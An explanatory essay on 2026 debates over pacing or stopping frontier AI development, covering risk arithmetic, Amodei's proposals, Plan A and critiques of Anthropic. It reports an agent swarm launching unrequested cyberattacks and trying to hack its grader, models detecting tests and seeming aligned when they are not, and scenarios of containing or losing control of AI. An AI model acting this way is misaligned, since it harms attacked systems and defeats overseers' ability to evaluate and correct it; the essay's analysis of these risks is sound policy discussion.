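Goff (2025) defines two kinds of danger, state risk and transition risk. State risk is the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. It recurs every year, as the danger of nuclear war does for as long as large arsenals exist. Transition risk comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once that technology is established. The first attempt to run a superintelligence would be an example. Both add to the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

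Suppose a dangerous stage carries a state risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 20 years at the normal speed of progress. That adds up to about 4%, and the experiments needed to leave the stage add another 1%, for a total of about 5%. If the experiments are equally risky at any speed, faster progress always lowers the total risk. Doubling the speed halves the time spent in danger and cuts the total to 3%, while halving the speed raises it to 9%.

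Haste may make the experiments themselves more dangerous, however. In the table, the yearly risk from experiments quadruples each time the speed doubles.

| Speed of progress | Years in the stage | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Normal | 20 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Double | 10 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Four times | 5 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Eight times | 2.5 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |

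The safest speed here is twice the normal one, and going eight times as fast is as bad as going half as fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the same general conclusion in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026). When risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiment, it is possible to go too fast, but the safest speed is never zero as long as any state risk remains. They add that growth makes societies richer and therefore willing to give up more for safety. The abstract of a later version of their work, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes the safest growth rate as typically positive and possibly high.

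Supporters of faster AI development have cited the result. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, for example, presents it under the words "Why faster may be safer". But the 2024 paper's conclusion applies when all technology speeds up equally, including safety, and a race between AI labs may speed up capability much more than safety. *Book Review*, a critique of the argument, adds that the argument holds better for dangers that persist from year to year than for those that come with a new technology. Loss of control over the first superintelligence is mostly a danger of the second kind.

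The model is also a better argument against stopping forever than against a pause. In the example, waiting an extra year adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, so the delay makes the world safer if that year's safety work lowers the transition risk by more than that. This is a fifth of the transition risk if that risk is 1%, but only a fiftieth if it is 10%. Whether someone thinks a year's delay makes the world safer therefore depends largely on how dangerous they think the transition is.

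### The cost of delayed benefits

Delay would also do harm even if no catastrophe ever happened, because people would wait longer for the cures and wealth that AI may bring. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in safety would justify the wait. Six million is about 0.075% of the eight billion people alive. On a plain count of expected deaths, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a slowdown at the frontier.

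In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the amount of extinction risk that faster growth could justify depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Very fast growth can justify a good deal of risk if each doubling of consumption is worth at least as much to people as the one before. If each doubling is worth less, the gains from growth have a ceiling, and society should accept very little risk however fast the economy grows.

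### Distrust of the warnings

Some opponents of a slowdown do not trust the people who call for one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained in response that the company compared AI to nuclear weapons, warned that self-improving AI could end humanity, and then raced ahead anyway. Outlook Business quotes him as saying, "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought that Anthropic, ahead of its share sale, was talking up an option it had no plan to take. The political economist Andrew Hall was milder and found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently.

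A related suspicion is that warnings about safety benefit the companies already in front. Governments might respond to them by requiring tests and licences. If compliance cost each developer $20 million a year, the expense would be trivial for a company that has just raised $81 billion but could put a start-up out of business. A general slowdown might also keep the current leaders in front. These effects could follow even if the people who first raised the alarm were sincere.

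This is a good reason to look closely at who gains from a particular rule, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. They also apply the same suspicion to the China argument, since technology companies, which gain from light regulation, do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat.

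Sacks's charge of hypocrisy may well be fair, but it doesn't support leaving the labs alone. If companies believe their product could end humanity and still won't slow down, that is a reason for someone else to set limits.

Distrust of the labs' warnings is also hard to reconcile with fear of China. An AI system that could disarm a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying its owners. Anyone who thinks the United States must build such a system first, and that the labs' alarm is overblown, needs a separate reason to expect that the system will obey.

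## The case for slowing down together

Some people want frontier AI built but think the labs are now building it too fast. Dario Amodei became the most prominent of them on September 12, 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its effort into safety, but he had become convinced that this was not enough. He argued that labs also had to limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work could keep up. More money can pay for more researchers, but it can't give them more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

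### What changed Amodei's mind

The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that evaluated its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet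 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The incident is good evidence that current agents can go badly wrong together. The 6-to-12-month figure is less well supported, since Amodei offered it as a worry and it depends on how long the recent acceleration lasts. Still, the two reasons strengthen each other, because the faster models improve, the less time developers have to correct such faults while the damage is still small.

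Under Amodei's version of pacing, developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research. The public would also have more time to debate how it wants the technology used.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need progressively wider agreement.

The first step is for each frontier lab to admit **embedded evaluators**, a team from an outside organisation such as METR with about the same access as employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Without an arrangement like this, no lab could be confident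 that its rivals had slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for other labs.

The second step is **coordination among democracies**. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law would prevent such agreements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that the American lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down. If they slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

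**Global coordination**, the third step, would therefore have to include China. Amodei described several possible agreements, from easier to harder. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

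Leopold Aschenbrenner objects to AI treaties on the grounds that even a few months' lead might be decisive, and his objection applies to this comparison. A speed limit would be safe only if a country that secretly broke it could not get far ahead before the others noticed.

### Who agreed, and to what

The heads of three rival labs responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Staff at frontier labs also supported the cause in an open letter that gathered more than 1,300 signatures.

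Of these endorsements, Altman's was the most specific. He promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and said it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he says that progress would remain rapid under pacing, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take resources. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had also called for international methods of deciding when development should slow or stop. Hassabis endorsed the general direction and Musk agreed with the conclusion, but neither statement committed a lab to any action. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

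### Five principles for legislation

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second essay, which proposes that the law should require much of what the first had asked labs to do. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share key sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.
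2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones.
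5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first two principles cover internal use as well as sales, so they would apply to research a lab does with a model before releasing it.

The fourth is the most novel. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement while still allowing AI to do routine research jobs that labs have long given it, such as writing code to filter data. He proposes separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed training its next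 model.

Amodei wants a federal law of this kind to set a minimum, and would leave states free to go further in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that complying with the law should not protect a lab from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. To stop China from catching up in the meantime, he would combine these rules with strict export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad, better protection of models against theft, and a crackdown on distillation.

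### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait doesn't delay research by 60 days, because staff can continue with the previous model. The delay depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose it would make research *r* times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of *W* days, the old model helps staff do work that would have taken *W/r* days with the new one, so the loss is:

*delay = W × (1 − 1/r)*

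If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets research back by 30 days. If the model would raise the speed by only a tenth, the delay is between five and six days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when its models improve in large jumps, which is also when caution is most useful. Delays from successive models add up, so three doublings in a row would set research back by 90 days.

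More detailed estimates come from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to calculate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated the delay to earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are middle values from wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so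 a lab might avoid that version of the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

Both calculations rely on the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. But if they are even roughly right, the waiting period would provide about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle, on which he and Lifland disagree. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs may use for AI research. A cap wouldn't require regulators to judge how safe each model is. Lifland says disputes over such judgments are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

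Lifland also thinks Amodei underestimates how much time alignment needs. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. A slowdown by the United States alone could not last that long without letting China overtake it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had already proposed a longer slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026. The group's director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously led *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. *Plan A*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", describes year by year what might happen if the American government made good decisions and every other government acted in its own interest. In this scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

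Plan A is based on an agreement between the United States and China that Axios' *First look* describes as a "verified slowdown". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

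Existing companies would keep training and selling models in these data centres, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. The countries would raise it quickly from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as able as the greatest human experts. Very large numbers of these models would then work on alignment and other problems such as disease.

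The authors chose that level because they think people could still control such models without being sure of their aims. Guards and slow network connections would keep the models inside the data centres, while people and other AI systems monitored them. The plan doesn't rely on these measures to hold a superintelligence, so nobody would build one until researchers had solved alignment. Alexander stresses that the 2040 date is partly for the story's convenience, and that people should wait until 2100 if the work took that long.

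The pause at expert level could not safely last forever. Arms control treaties tend to break down after a few years or decades, and improving chips and algorithms would make a secret project easier to run. Either country might also be hiding the remaining 1.5% of its chips. One estimate is that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That last estimate is the plan's answer to Aschenbrenner, because a few months' lead is no longer decisive if cheating takes ten years to succeed. But the figure depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. One commenter on the group's announcement objected that researchers might find a far more efficient algorithm, after which a superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing AI discoveries, whereas Plan A would have labs publish nearly everything except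 the models. Others replied that the plan already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress requires a lot of compute anyway.

Political agreement may be a bigger obstacle. The authors think China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. By the same reasoning, the United States would be giving up its lead. People who want to stay ahead would accept that only if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared sharing it with China. The authors consider the plan plausible enough to aim for but don't present it as likely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. In Alexander's summary of the scenario, the world is otherwise on course for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion that ends either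 in human extinction or in permanent rule by a small technological elite.

### The alternatives to Plan A

Lifland would begin by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would turn to Plan B only if a determined attempt at a deal had failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened. Under Plan B, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

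Plan S, like Plan A, relies on an international agreement, but it would delay superintelligence for much longer. The Plan A scenario says Plan S might even be the better plan. One person who worked on the scenario favours two alternatives, a version of Plan S that aims for a delay of more than 25 years and a variant of Plan A that relies on restricting the supply of chips. Plan A itself restrains algorithms and allows many more data centres.

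| Proposal | Who has to agree | Main brake on development | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | The US government | A wait of 60–90 days before a new model helps with research | About 2 to 5 months |
| Plan B | The US government | The slowest pace that keeps the United States ahead | Roughly the US lead, plus any delay it can impose on China |
| Plan A | The United States and China | A shared limit on capability, in inspected data centres | About 10 years |
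| Plan A with restricted chips | The United States and China | A tight limit on the supply of compute | 15 to 30 years |
| Plan S | The United States and China | A much longer international slowdown | More than 25 years in one version |

The table shows that how long superintelligence could be delayed depends heavily on China. The American lead in capability was about eight months in the spring of 2026, so Plan B might provide less than a year of delay unless the United States could also hold China back. The proposals that would delay superintelligence by a decade or more all require a deal with China.

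A longer delay is useful only if people do something with it, a point Amodei made when he criticized the calls for a pause in 2023. In the discussion of Plan S, one commenter suggested using the extra decades to raise human intelligence, because alignment might be too hard for people as they are now. The reply was that most people would be very unlikely to adopt such technology within 30 years, even if it worked. Plan A makes the delay easier to use, because AI systems would do alignment research during the pause. Its weakness is that people would have to rely on research by systems that might not be aligned themselves.

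### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but the wrong person to decide how fast AI should develop. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be reconciled. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released the same day as the first essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

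Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that they are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply to work for the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much as its staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

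Some critics suspect that these proposals, like other safety rules, favour the companies already in front. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which would give the company an advantage over its competitors. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their own favour.

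Amodei's November essay addresses part of this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to go along with the others could endanger the public. His principles would give evaluators the legal backing that Karpf found missing in September, and would let the government block a model that Anthropic wanted to train. They leave open who would choose and pay the evaluators. A law could have a regulator do both and charge the labs for it. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though evaluators might still hope to be hired by a lab.

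The rules could protect incumbents or help their rivals, depending on how they are designed. Compulsory tests and audits favour large companies. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leader's best model while rivals use theirs freely. A limit on the whole industry's rate of progress would keep the current order in place if every lab had to slow down by the same proportion, but would let followers catch up if it only capped how capable a model could be.

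Sacks's challenge is harder to dismiss, since nothing prevents a lab from slowing down a little by itself. Anthropic has now done so with its 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. That gap is consistent with Sacks's suspicion, but also with a company sincerely wanting a slowdown and fearing it will lose its place if it goes first.

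## The case that the labs should stop

Under Amodei's plan, the labs would keep building stronger models, but more slowly. Other people think the labs should stop, at least until someone knows how to control an AI more capable than its makers. They want every lab to stop, but direct some of their harshest criticism at Anthropic, the lab best known for worrying about safety.

Critics who want the labs to stop argue that nobody knows how to align a system more capable than people. If so, a careful lab at the frontier can't make such a system safe, and its work mostly speeds up AI development. Some critics add that a respected lab does extra harm because its reputation brings talent, money and political goodwill into the race.

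### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, make the best-known argument for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die.

Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, not by writing its aims into it directly. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because it led them to nourishing food. Once people were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI that gains new options might likewise pursue something its makers never intended.

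Engineers normally find such faults by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works only until an AI is able to overpower humanity, because after that people would not survive a failure to learn from it. A method that researchers could test only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time they used it on an AI that powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has gone.

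Suppose, for illustration, that a method has a 50% chance of working each time. A team with five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 50% for a team with only one attempt. In a race, every lab may also have to succeed, unless the first aligned superintelligence can protect the world from the other labs' failures. If five labs each had, say, an independent 90% chance of aligning their own superintelligence, the chance that all five would succeed is only 59%.

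A common objection to stopping is that capability grows in many steps, so developers can learn from each model's failures before building the next. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, did little damage and helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. But developers learn less this way when the steps are large, or when models can tell a test from real use. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models knowing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher concludes that pacing alone will not be enough. If models increasingly seem aligned whether or not they are, extra months of testing will reveal little about how they would behave with nobody in control.

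Even so, the first-attempt argument shows only that people could not undo a failure. The likelihood of failure depends on the earlier claim that training seldom produces the aims developers want. Someone who thinks training usually gets close enough can accept that there is only one attempt and still expect it to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would put advanced AI chips under supervision and outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Anthony Aguirre heads, organised a narrower call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The ban would not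 apply to existing AI and could be temporary, though experts disagree so much that scientific consensus might take decades.

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause on training the largest models. The institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that nobody heeded the request. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

### How a careful lab could make the race worse

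Anthropic says it needs the strongest models for its safety research. Those models also write the code for their successors and bring in the revenue to train them, so a lab can hardly build them for safety research without also speeding up capabilities. Critics argue that frontier development mostly does the latter, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have lately advanced about twice as fast as before is consistent with that view. But nobody has a comparable figure for safety research, so the estimate doesn't prove the critics right.

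The argument about legitimacy is easiest to see in hiring. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of them might have refused to build frontier models for a lab they considered reckless. Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people. It also attracts people with standing in government. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI plan, took a full-time job there and then said he would step down as chair of a public research agency.

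Concern about safety can itself become a reason to race. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

The argument is weaker for capital, because Anthropic's fast-growing revenue probably did more to attract investors than its reputation for caution. And some of the researchers it hired would presumably have gone to OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead and sped up the race there.

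Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. If it has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 20% chance of losing control of it if it does, the chance of both happening is 10%. For a rival with a 10% chance of being first and a 40% chance of then losing control, the chance is 4%.

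### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

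The organisers were more specific in their announcement, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to a unilateral pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's documents support the factual part of the first charge. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the same day, cites the company's share filing, in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that the company might "imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute also cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Max Tegmark,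 who chairs the institute, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on this count.

The institute overstates the consensus when it writes that experts agree the pursuit of self-improvement will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. Experts at the Georgetown workshop on automated AI research disagreed even about how far automation would go. The institute also quotes the statement as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but those words do not appear in the published text.

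More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Soares, Aguirre, the leaders of PauseAI (a campaign to halt frontier development), the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. So did Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long been sceptical that AI threatens human survival, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which promotes openly shared models.

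These people could sign the same text because it doesn't ask for a halt. A PauseAI leader can endorse it for what it says about the race, and an accelerationist for its complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Some signatories run or fund other AI companies, so they also have a commercial interest. The signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic but are much weaker evidence of how many people want the labs to stop.

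### Warnings from inside the labs

Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a lab under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had limited experience of how it makes decisions. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting its stock.

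Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger considers today's models low risk and worries instead about recursive self-improvement. His 10% figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but his statement about the missing plan carries more weight because making that plan is his job.

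Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The chance that it actually does so is lower. He also fears that China could steal a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that the American labs would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He gives no single current approach to alignment better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion.

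None of the three has called for the permanent end of frontier AI. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, wants the labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Coxon hopes American labs will agree to pace their work, and thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees, including Anthropic co-founders, signed an open letter about the danger, but Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its share sale, where the protesters went further and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

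### What would happen if one lab left

Advocates of a halt mostly want rules that bind everyone. Aguirre says Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for self-improvement and push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same. If Anthropic stopped without such a law, the field might slow down, carry on as before, or be led by less careful developers.

If a lab stops, the direct effect on speed depends on its lead and on what its rivals do next. Suppose the leading lab would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its nearest rival, at its present speed, would reach it in 27.

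| Rivals' response when the leader leaves | First lab arrives after | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on at the same speed | 27 months | 3 months' delay |
| They become 10% slower | 30 months | 6 months' delay |
| They become 10% faster | 24.5 months | About 2 weeks' delay |
| They become 20% faster | 22.5 months | Arrival 6 weeks sooner |

If the leading lab stopped, its rivals might slow down because they had nobody to chase and no better model to copy, or they might speed up by hiring its researchers and taking over its chips. Anthropic has signed deals for $500 billion of compute, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, and other companies would want most of that capacity if Anthropic gave it up. No lab has ever left the frontier while leading it, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger. But if the lead is only a few weeks, as some observers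 think, the direct delay would be negligible.

Leaving could matter more by changing what governments do. Coxon's departure is a small example. Losing one researcher can't have slowed Anthropic much, but his announcement drew more than 115 million views. His warning helped give the debate about self-improving AI new urgency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Amodei called for pacing four days after the announcement, but he gave other reasons for his essay, so Coxon may have influenced only its reception. Governments would find it much harder to ignore a whole company that gave up a trillion-dollar business.

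Whether that possibility justifies leaving depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a lab's exit makes an effective worldwide halt 5 percentage points more likely. An optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the careful lab builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. Leaving then raises the risk from 20% to 28.5%. For a pessimist who puts the two figures at 95% and 96%, careful developers make almost no difference, and leaving lowers the risk from 95% to about 91%. Two people can therefore agree about how rivals and governments would react and still disagree about whether Anthropic should quit.

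Connor Martin, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow and former Treasury official, says the labs see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also sees "a collective fatalism" in the industry, which assumes that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible and so prefers pacing development to pausing it indefinitely.

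### Anthropic's reply

A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains committed to showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Amodei answered critics in more detail in October 2026, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos and support for a California safety law. He argued that these far outweighed the actions its critics had listed, some of which he accepted were mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

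This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's concern is only branding, but a weaker one to people who want a halt, because a lab can make real sacrifices while building something it doesn't know how to control.

On November 30, Amodei again rejected a complete pause, but he said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and use the time to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that investors will tolerate at least a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

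## How much AI is already speeding up AI development

The value of Anthropic's six-week delay depends on how fast the labs are moving. If AI has doubled the pace of development, six weeks holds back as much progress as twelve weeks would have before. The change in pace is hard to measure because the best data belongs to companies that have commercial reasons to boast and to keep secrets. Until the autumn of 2026, the public had to rely mainly on what people said about their own work and on how much code they produced.

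### Surveys and lines of code

In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the gain in speed to exceed the gain in value, since people may, for example, spend the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

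People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used models from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so it is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than of how AI affects developers' speed now.

METR similarly criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence,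 including its own tests. The weak survey had supported the reassuring conclusion, so distrust of self-reports does not always favour the sceptics.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic offered a harder number. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for research. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, which combines two inputs that each make the other more useful. If coding and everything else a researcher does matter equally, it becomes:

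*research output = √(code × other work)*

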